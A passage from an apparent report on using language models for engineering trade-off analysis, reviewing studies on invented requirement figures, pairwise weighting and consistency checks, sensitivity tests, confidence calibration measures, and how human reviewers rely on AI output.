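Two analysts then read Claude's highest-scoring set and found serious faults. Claude set the maximum acceptable cost of one vehicle at $383 million, compared with $0.6 million in the experts' version. It allowed $25 million for owning and running the whole fleet, where the experts allowed $3.5 billion. A fleet can't cost a fifteenth as much as one of its vehicles, so at least one of Claude's figures must be wrong, regardless of what the experts thought. The experts' figures are consistent with each other, because $3.5 billion would pay for a few thousand vehicles at $0.6 million each and leave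 money to run them. But Bulldog never existed, so their $0.6 million can't be checked against a real price.

Other differences are harder to call errors. When asked for the vehicle's environmental attributes, Claude specified temperatures from −20 to +60 °C, along with sandstorms, rain, snow and fog. The experts had written only that the system must comply with environmental laws and treaties. Topcu and colleagues call Claude's answer a premature requirement, because this document should describe needs and leave exact specifications for later. They found the same fault in more than half of 35 similar answers. They are right that nothing in the prompt supports those two temperatures. But they accept that heat and dust are the right kind of information under a Defense Department definition, and a real vehicle would eventually need a temperature limit.

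Current models would probably avoid the mistake about costs. Invented limits are likely to remain a problem, because even a much stronger model can't supply the correct figure if nobody has decided it. An engineer can catch both kinds of error by asking for the source of every number and checking that related numbers agree, such as whether the unit cost multiplied by the quantity is below the total.

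### Missing context

*LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (Cervantes, Cai and Kazman, 2026) compared the decisions of models and human architects on several design problems. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted the suggestions, because the models frequently lacked context and were inconsistent. Inconsistency is a weakness of the model, but context is often missing because the question left it out, and a human expert given the same question might do no better.

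A question about which material is better can have more than one correct answer if it leaves out a fact such as how the part will be loaded. Suppose someone asks whether steel or aluminium gives the lighter part for a required stiffness. For a rod under tension, the mass is proportional to density divided by Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching. With density in kilograms per cubic metre and the modulus in gigapascals, that gives 7,850 ÷ 200 for steel and 2,700 ÷ 70 for aluminium, or about 39 for each, so the two rods weigh about the same. For a solid square beam that must resist bending, and whose thickness the engineer can choose, the mass is proportional to density divided by the square root of the modulus. That gives 555 for steel and 323 for aluminium, so the aluminium beam is 42% lighter.

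Bulldog is the closest these studies come to mechanical engineering. None of them compares a model's choice of material with an expert's, so their results apply to such choices only by analogy.

Thin documentation has a similar effect. In *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (2026), Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel had two models from 2024, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, rate the documents of two software projects. The models scored 25 statements from 0 to 4, including one on whether the documents justified the key decisions. Their scores differed from the average of two architects' scores by 27% for the project with extensive documents and by 43% for the one with only basic information. If these are percentages of the scale, the second result is no better than chance, because two people who picked scores at random would differ by 40% on average. The architects may have filled the gaps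 from their own experience, which the models couldn't do.

Elberzhager and colleagues developed a quality check for an online marketplace where German towns choose software. In the finished service, ordinary code checks most criteria, and a model handles only a few that are hard to program. It leaves out some criteria because judging them would require knowing how a particular town organises its work.

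Extra context helps, but experts can still disagree about the result. Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025), in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, a step-by-step design method and prioritised requirements for a ticket-selling system. Two professional architects who reviewed the design agreed that it covered ticket selection and payment, but only partly covered order confirmation, ticket delivery and a rush of simultaneous buyers. They disagreed about user login, which one considered fully covered and the other only partly, so a model that took either side would have contradicted one of them.

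Agreement with experts can be just as hard to interpret. In another test, Cervantes and colleagues had the model design a hotel pricing system that had a published solution. The model's design shared several main ideas with the published one, including a division into small services, but the researchers note that these choices are very common today. A model that always recommended the usual architecture would also have matched the experts.

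Researchers could separate error from ordinary disagreement by having several experts do the same task independently, then checking whether the model differs from them more than they differ from each other. The studies by Capilla, Zhou and Topcu and their colleagues each used a single reference answer per problem. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) also notes that studies of AI in software architecture are often small. An engineer who disagrees with a model can still look for the cause. If the facts differ, the engineer can check which are true. If the facts are the same but the priorities differ, the responsible engineer has to choose between the priorities.

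### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Few people can readily say that reliability deserves 60% of the weight. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Saaty (1987) presents as a method of measurement in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, people instead compare two criteria at a time and rate their relative importance on a scale from 1 to 9. *Pharmaceutical supply chain risk assessment in Iran using analytic hierarchy process* uses 1 for equal criteria, 3 for a moderate preference, 5 for a strong one and 7 for a very strong one.

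Suppose someone says that reliability is twice as important as speed, and speed is three times as important as cost. Reliability should then be 2 × 3 = 6 times as important as cost. People's answers are rarely this consistent, and the consistency ratio measures how much they conflict. With three criteria, calculating the ratio takes three steps.

t = ∛(rating given ÷ rating implied)

λ = 1 + t + 1/t

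consistency ratio = ((λ − 3) ÷ 2) ÷ 0.58

λ is exactly 3 when the answers fit together, and it grows as they diverge. The 0.58 is the average value of (λ − 3) ÷ 2 when someone fills in the ratings at random, so a ratio of 1 means that the answers are about as consistent as random ones. The usual limit is 0.1.

If the person rates reliability over cost at 4 instead of 6, t is 0.874, λ is 3.018 and the ratio is about 0.02. If the person rates them equal (1), λ rises to 3.367 and the ratio to about 0.32. Each weight in the table is the cube root of the product of that criterion's three ratings (including a 1 for the criterion against itself), divided by the sum of the three cube roots.

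| Reliability over cost | Reliability | Speed | Cost | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 56% | 32% | 12% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 53% | 33% | 14% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 48% | 35% | 17% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.32 |

Every rating from 3 to 9 passes, so the test catches only large contradictions. It also can't detect priorities that are wrong but consistent. Someone who reversed all three comparisons would get the same ratio.

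Models often fail even this lenient test. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, produce criteria and pairwise ratings for 20 decisions in areas such as electronics, travel and health. Only 67 of the 117 sets of ratings (57.3%) stayed within the limit, and the other 50 needed correction. The ratings were still far from random, with an average ratio of 0.105 and a worst of 0.404. Most of the decisions were everyday choices, not engineering ones, and no people rated the same criteria for comparison.

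Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that adjusts the ratings until they pass, while keeping the weights as close as possible to the originals. It repaired all 117 sets and cut the average ratio to 0.007. A model with such a program could repair its ratings before showing them to anyone, so a low ratio in an AI-written report is weak evidence of careful judgment. The program can also change the wrong rating. If someone rates reliability and cost as equally important, raising that rating from 1 to 3 brings the ratio under the limit. But the person may have meant that rating and made the mistake in calling speed 3 times as important as cost. Only the person who gave the ratings can say which one to change.

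The choice of criteria can matter as much as their weights. In a case study by Wu and colleagues, a head of procurement used their system to choose printers for a remote team. GPT-5.2 proposed 15 detailed criteria, but these covered only 59.1% of the material in customer reviews. In the uncovered material, the procurement head found many complaints about clogged printheads. Adding printhead reliability as a criterion moved the second-placed printer into first.

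In a second case, a management professor choosing a Paris hotel for a business trip deleted four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings and workspace in the room, because no review mentioned them. Wu and colleagues call these "hallucinated criteria". That seems too harsh, since business travellers care how far they are from their meetings even if earlier guests didn't write about it. The professor could have used a map to score distance, which the reviews didn't cover.

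### Testing whether the weights matter

A short calculation can show whether a plausible change in a weight would alter the choice. Call the hash table with a sorted index design A, and the tree alone design B. Suppose A scores 9 on speed and 4 on cost, because it needs more memory, while B scores 6 on speed and 8 on cost. Higher scores are better, so a high cost score means a cheap design. If speed has weight w and cost has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

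A = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

B = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

A wins when 4 + 5w > 8 − 2w, which happens when w, the weight on speed, is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights B wins 7 to 6.5, and with 60% on speed A wins 7 to 6.8.

Pairwise ratings can hide how close the choice between A and B is. If someone rates speed and cost as equal, w is 0.5 and B wins, but at 2, the next step on the scale, w is 0.67 and A wins. The consistency ratio can't help here because it checks ratings against each other, and two criteria need only one rating.

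The same test is worth running on the scores, especially if a model supplied them. A model's scores can vary between runs and may also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the designs.

| Change to the scores | A wins if speed's weight exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A scores 8 on speed instead of 9 | 0.67 |
| B scores 7 on cost instead of 8 | 0.50 |

If the responsible engineer gives speed a weight of 0.3 or 0.8, none of these changes affects the choice, so there is no need to settle whether A's speed deserves an 8 or a 9. If the weight is 0.6, a single point on one score determines the choice, and the engineer should replace the scores with measurements and price quotes before relying on the totals.

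Real units also make the question easier to answer. Design A gains three points on speed and loses four on cost. If those points stand for saving 1 millisecond per request and spending an extra $2,000 a month, the engineer can ask the people who pay for the service whether the time saved is worth the money. They don't need to know anything about weights to answer. If nobody can say what a point stands for, it is too early to combine the scores.

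### What the model can draft and what people must supply

These studies support using a model for the arithmetic and for the parts of a comparison where extra suggestions are easy to reject. They give much less support for relying on its ratings of how bad a risk is or how much a criterion matters.

| Part of the comparison | What a model can draft | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives and criteria | A long list, merged from several runs | Problems they have had with similar systems, and the final list |
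| Quality scenarios | The wording, with blanks for the numbers | The numbers, such as how long an outage users can tolerate |
| Risks and sensitivity points | Candidates, each with the decision that causes it | Facts about their own system, and how serious each risk is |
| Scores | A rule for turning measurements into points | The measurements and prices |
| Weights | Questions to ask, and the consistency and sensitivity calculations | The answers |
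| Rationale | Arguments for and against every alternative | The reasons that actually decided the choice |

If a prompt asks for complete scenarios, the model will probably fill in missing numbers with something like "within two minutes", and readers may mistake the figure for a real requirement. Telling the model to write "unknown" wherever nobody has supplied a number gives the team a list of questions to answer.

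The people who can answer are often not the ones typing the prompt. Operators who have restarted the service at night know how long recovery really takes. The developers who will maintain design A know how hard it is to keep two structures consistent. Procurement staff know the price of memory, and customers know which delays they notice. For a bridge, the maintenance crew and the people who cross it every day would have similar knowledge.

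These groups may want different weights and still prefer the same option. If the operators put speed at 0.4 and the product manager puts it at 0.55, the tree scores higher for both because both weights are below 0.57, so they don't need to agree on a weight. If the sales team puts speed at 0.7, the hash table with the index scores higher. The responsible engineer then has to decide whose priority counts for more, and should record that choice along with the design.

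## How much the model's stated confidence is worth

When asked how sure it is of a claim, a model will reply with a number, such as 90%. In recent studies these numbers carried some information, especially from the strongest models, but they were usually too high on hard questions and often failed to single out the wrong answers. An engineer short of time therefore can't safely accept the claims marked 99% and check only those marked 60%. None of these studies tested trade-off analysis; the closest used programming tasks and engineering exam questions.

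### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model has good confidence calibration if the claims it marks 80% turn out right 80% of the time, the claims it marks 60% turn out right 60% of the time, and so on. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten points each. For each bin they compare the average stated confidence, c, with the share of claims that were right, a. If the bins hold n₁, n₂ and so on of the N claims, then

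ECE = (n₁/N)·|a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N)·|a₂ − c₂| + …

A perfect score is 0. The result depends partly on where the bins begin and end, which is one reason why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rely mainly on the Brier score. It needs no bins:

Brier score = the average of (p − y)² over all claims,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and honesty gives the best expected score. If a model is right 75% of the time, stating 75% scores 0.1875 and stating 100% scores 0.25.

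Some similar measures reward overstated confidence. *Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidence in code reasoning, reports ECE but calculates it as the average of |y − p| over single claims, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On that measure, a model that is right 75% of the time would score 0.375 if it stated 75% confidence and 0.25, a better score, if it claimed certainty. The paper's Brier scores don't have this fault.

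### Good calibration can still miss the errors

An engineer deciding what to recheck needs the model to state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. This property is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

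Suppose a model makes 20 claims at 95% confidence and 20 at 70%, and 15 in each group are right. The stated confidence is 20 points too high in one group and 5 points too low in the other, so

ECE = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125.

Each group contains five errors, so an engineer who rechecks only the 70% claims will find five of the ten errors, the same number they would find on average by rechecking 20 claims at random. The table compares this model with two other invented models that are also right on 30 of 40 claims.

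| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by rechecking the 20 least confident claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 95% (15 right), 20 at 70% (15 right) | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.50 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 at 75% (30 right) | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 5 of 10 on average |
| 20 at 95% (19 right), 20 at 55% (11 right) | 0 | 0.148 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, alongside ECE, which measures calibration. The Brier score reflects both qualities, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 98% scores about 0.02, where 0 is perfect, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong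 ones.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

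The LifeEval test separates difficulty from subject matter. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but only a little over half as much as it should have.

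*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that models were more overconfident in rare programming languages, and that weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones. In a trade-off analysis, a model's stated 90% confidence may therefore be too low for an algorithm's textbook growth rate and much too high for the latency of an unusual data structure on the company's own server.

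Five of Michael and colleagues' models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six, and their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150. They also gave finer estimates, stating a multiple of five 61.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the others. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, likewise found that training for reasoning made stated confidence more accurate on reasoning tasks. But small models trained this way became much less likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions.

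### Long tasks and code

Reasoning models lost this advantage on longer tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks and asked them after every tool call how likely they were to succeed. All ten were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. This may be because a model can estimate a life expectancy from facts it has already learned, whereas the success of a repair depends on code it may not have read and tests it cannot see.

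The Sonnet models became better early in a task at distinguishing tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but later became worse at this than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail. Several recovered this ability when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished answer, so an estimate requested after the work is probably more useful than one requested partway through.

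In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Each model could solve about half of its contracts, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time, even when shown their earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made more money, but its AUROC did not improve, meaning it got no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil.

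Wang and colleagues' tasks are closer to the static reasoning that engineers ask for. Six models predicted what short programs would do without running them. When predicting a function's output, DeepSeek-Reasoner had a Brier score of 0.017, while DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length, had 0.257. Some of that gap must come from accuracy rather than calibration. When predicting which line would run next, even DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 0.232, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

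### The model's own answers

Part of a model's excess confidence depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this by showing models a question with an answer, placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and asking how likely the answer was to be right. Six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale of words (the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 26%"). GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

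The researchers suggest telling the model that its answer came from the user when asking how confident it is. This greatly improved calibration in their main test, partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question and three were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The improvement was smaller on open-ended versions of the questions, but still between 6 and 18 points of expected calibration error (ECE), depending on how the researchers measured confidence. An engineer can get the same effect by pasting the model's claim into a new conversation without adding an opinion about it.

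Asking the model to doubt itself is riskier. Wang and colleagues told models to imagine that their answer was wrong and then restate their confidence. DeepSeek-Chat's Brier score for predicting outputs improved from 0.257 to 0.194, but Qwen3-32B's score for predicting whether a line of code would run worsened from 0.046 to 0.256.

### Confidence and willingness to answer

A stated 90% may also reflect the model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Across all the tests, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

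For the four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The probabilities these models assigned internally to each answer option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80 after calibration, but many commercial services don't reveal them. For the reasoning models, stated confidence did better than the internal probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

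Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness and the model declined to answer whenever that estimate fell below some threshold. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could account for. The remainder predicted whether the model would answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was right (0.49). An earlier study of four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), also found that stated confidence was worse than calibrated internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but added information about when a model would decline to answer. Two equally accurate models could therefore state quite different confidence levels because one answers more readily.

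### The newest models

The best recent models do much better than these averages. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing every answer with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score.

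*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured how closely language models' stated confidence matched their accuracy when labelling texts. The median expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. It was above 0.157 for each of the other 16 language models tested.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On an easy chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its confidence averaged only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 97.8%, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. Sánchez also tested six companies' leading models on questions that required linking facts across a folder of financial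 documents. When the folder included irrelevant documents, accuracy on the questions with the most steps ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez concludes that stated confidence did not fully reflect the errors. Several of the conclusions depend on how the automatic grader treated borderline answers, so small differences between the models mean little.

Stated confidence had some value even on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the remaining 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. Confidence ratings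 this accurate can help decide which conjecture to try first, but the proofs still need to be checked.

### Asking for confidence claim by claim

The invented reply about the service with 10 million records might end with "I am 90% confident in the hash table", but the engineer can't tell from this what the remaining 10% of doubt is about. It helps to split the reply into testable claims and ask the model how confident it is in each.

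| Claim | Stated confidence (invented) | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A range query on the tree takes O(log n + m) steps | 99% | A derivation |
| The median hash table lookup takes 50 to 200 nanoseconds on the test server | 70% | A timed run |
| Fewer than one request in 110,000 is a range query | 60% | The request log |

With the invented latencies, the hash table is faster overall only if the last claim is true. A model that is 60% confident in that claim but 90% confident that the hash table is faster overall has contradicted itself, and the engineer can see this without running anything. "Lookup speed matters most" is a priority, so it doesn't belong in the table.

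The same model may state 70% confidence on a task in one run and 85% in the next. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, deals with this by averaging five estimates per task.

### Combining confidence with repeated sampling

Running the whole question again also shows whether the answer changes. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They took the most common answer and scored it as

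score = ½ × (share of runs that gave this answer) + ½ × (average stated confidence in those runs).

If four runs out of five choose the tree, with an average confidence of 90%, the score is ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.85. The score is used to rank answers and is not a probability. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 run | Agreement alone, 2 runs | Combined, 2 runs | Combined, 8 runs |
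|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Computer science | 0.720 | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.787 |

Most of the gain came from the second run. In engineering, six more runs added less than 0.01. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals had some weight.

These questions had definite answers, and most were multiple choice. For a trade-off analysis, the engineer first has to decide what counts as the same answer. That is easy for a growth rate or a recommended option. Two latency estimates might count as the same if they are within 20% of each other.

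### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model differ only by chance, so repetition can expose random mistakes but not mistakes that come from the shared model or prompt.

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers to each question. On one question in ten, a gap in its training makes it choose the wrong answer every time. On the other questions, it chooses wrongly in a random fifth of runs. A single run is then wrong 28% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs lowers that to 15%, and the majority of 21 runs to about 10%. More runs won't bring it below 10%, because every run agrees on the wrong answer to the questions affected by the gap.

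When Del and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on school mathematics problems, agreement among eight runs predicted whether an answer was correct less well (AUROC 0.597) than the confidence the model stated in a single run (0.671). This could happen if the runs repeated the same wrong answer, but errors in the test's answer key could also cause it.

The order numbers that were all multiples of 1,024 would cause the same problem. If the prompt doesn't mention them, twenty runs may all give about one step for a hash table lookup that takes about 305. Rewording the prompt or using another company's model reduces what the runs have in common, but the other model was probably trained on the same textbooks and still wouldn't have the order numbers.

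### Logging outcomes and refitting the numbers

A team that uses a model regularly can log the model's claims to find out how much its stated confidence is worth on the team's own work. Each entry needs the claim, the kind of claim, the stated confidence, the model version and the outcome. The team should pick some claims at random to check, because checking only those that look suspicious will make the model seem less accurate than it is.

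With enough checked cases, the team can use the log to correct new numbers. Platt scaling, the method Wang and colleagues used, replaces a stated probability p with

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A·p + B)),

where a program chooses A and B to make the logged outcomes as probable as possible. For example, if claims stated at 95% were right 80% of the time and claims stated at 70% were right half the time, A is about 5.55 and B about −3.88. A new claim stated at 85% then becomes about 70%.

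Refitting can't add discrimination that the original confidence numbers lacked. For the 40 claims at 95% and 70%, with 15 right in each group, the best fit is A = 0 and B = 1.10, which turns every number into 75%. The ECE falls from 0.125 to 0, but the engineer still can't tell from the numbers which claims are wrong. Something similar happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted the next line of code. Refitting cut its Brier score from 0.764 to 0.136, but it could have scored about the same by stating one low number every time. Wang and colleagues warn that refitted numbers often cluster in a narrow range, which makes it harder to see which outputs need checking.

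The team should also refit the model's stated confidence separately for each kind of claim. Suppose the model states 90% for both growth rates and latencies, and is right on 98% of the growth rates and 50% of the latencies. Refitting on a combined log with equal numbers of each would turn both into 74%, which is too low for growth rates and far too high for latencies.

A new model version needs a new log, because how readily it answers may have changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's own report on the model, found that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A team that kept using its Mythos 5 log would have been adjusting the new model's stated confidence based on the old model's record.

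## Reviewing an AI comparison without deferring to it

A log of outcomes can show a team how often its model is right, but not whether the person reviewing the output would notice a mistake. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of designs and picks the better design in 90 of them. A reviewer accepts 88 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. The reviewer's 95% acceptance rate looks well matched to the model's 90% accuracy, yet the reviewer caught only 3 of the 10 errors. Other reviewers with the same acceptance rate could catch as many as 5 errors or none.

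| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors caught | Right decisions, if rejecting an answer means choosing the other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 88 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 91 |
| C | 85 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 85 |

Reviewer C rejected five answers, all of them right, and did worse than someone who accepted everything.

Acceptance rates from real projects don't show how many errors reviewers missed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, but most rejections had to do with circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some studies found lower acceptance rates for agents than for people and others found higher rates for certain agents, although many of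 these studies use the same dataset. To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a team needs cases whose errors it already knows, for example because a colleague planted them. Ten cases are too few, since catching 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Engineers designing with a model

In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle parking app for a university campus. Each pair could choose how much to use GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two pairs worked without it, five used it to look things up, eight had it draft parts of the design, and three had it produce the whole document.

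Most participants, including novices, checked the answers carefully. They compared drafts with the requirements and deleted features that nobody had asked for. One pair found mistakes in the model's diagram by redrawing it. But starting from the model's draft sometimes cut short the search for other designs, an effect known as anchoring. Only three pairs sought alternatives, by repeating a prompt or clearing the conversation and starting again. Three pairs asked the model to make a decision for them. One wanted a widely supported framework that was easy to learn, and adopted the model's suggestion of React Native.

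Anchoring is harder to notice than a false statement, because every sentence in the draft may be true. The study can't show how much anchoring mattered, since every pair had access to the model. The sessions also took place in 2023 and early 2024. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a better first draft might anchor people more strongly.

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work on their own projects for an hour each and coded 2,013 actions for signs of biased thinking. They found such signs in 56.4% of the actions that involved a model and in 44% of the others. These labels are a rough guide at best, since developers later undid 30% of the model-related actions with a bias label and 29% of those without one. Fixation, or sticking to an early assumption despite contrary evidence, was more informative, as developers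 undid 43% of the actions with that label. One developer ran code from ChatGPT that contained a wrong file path, then kept copying the same block and blamed the environment.

Developers also rejected good suggestions. One developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT, then dismissed a correct one because it seemed to repeat the first.

### What reviewers of AI-written code rely on

Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by AI and hold it to a different standard of evidence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trust a pull request from an AI less than one from a person.

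| What respondents reported | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases most often settles approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour most often settle approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They partly rewrite difficult logic in order to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

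Reviewers have reason to distrust tests written by the same agent that wrote the code, but their own reasoning is least reliable on complicated code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, while greater complexity made developers accept more of the incorrect changes. So the caution that reviewers report in surveys may not carry over to their decisions.

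Some of the caution may also be misplaced. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without an explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI's version lower and 39 rated it higher. These gaps are upper limits, partly because the question about AI always came second. They are evidence of under-reliance only if the AI's changes deserve as much confidence as a person's, which a survey can't establish.

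People who check AI code on their own mostly just run it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts from researchers who program, mostly at US universities. Each described one task done with an AI tool and how they had judged the result. About 53% ran the code and 19% read it, while 3% used a test suite and 2% asked a colleague or supervisor. Running code reveals crashes, but a program that silently drops a tenth of the records will still finish without an error. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they described, but it was higher among those who were confident in the tool or in themselves. An engineer who is told that AI output has been checked should therefore ask how it was checked.

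None of these studies measured how often engineers catch errors in a trade-off analysis. Much of the evidence on remedies comes from experiments with trivia questions, feedback to students and distorted photographs, so it applies to engineering only by analogy.

### Asking for explanations

An explanation can help a reader see why an answer is wrong, but it can also make it more persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors' praise for students was effective. The researchers chose examples so that the AI's verdicts were right 80% of the time. The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors.

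| | No AI | AI verdict only | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 53% | 71% | 77% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 24% | 17% | 14% |
| Right overall | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| Time per example | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People also took almost twice as long with them, and the small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. A raw over-reliance figure can mislead because it includes mistakes people would have made anyway. People got 53% of the examples in the first row wrong without any AI, so the AI's verdict accounts for about 18 of the 71 percentage points.

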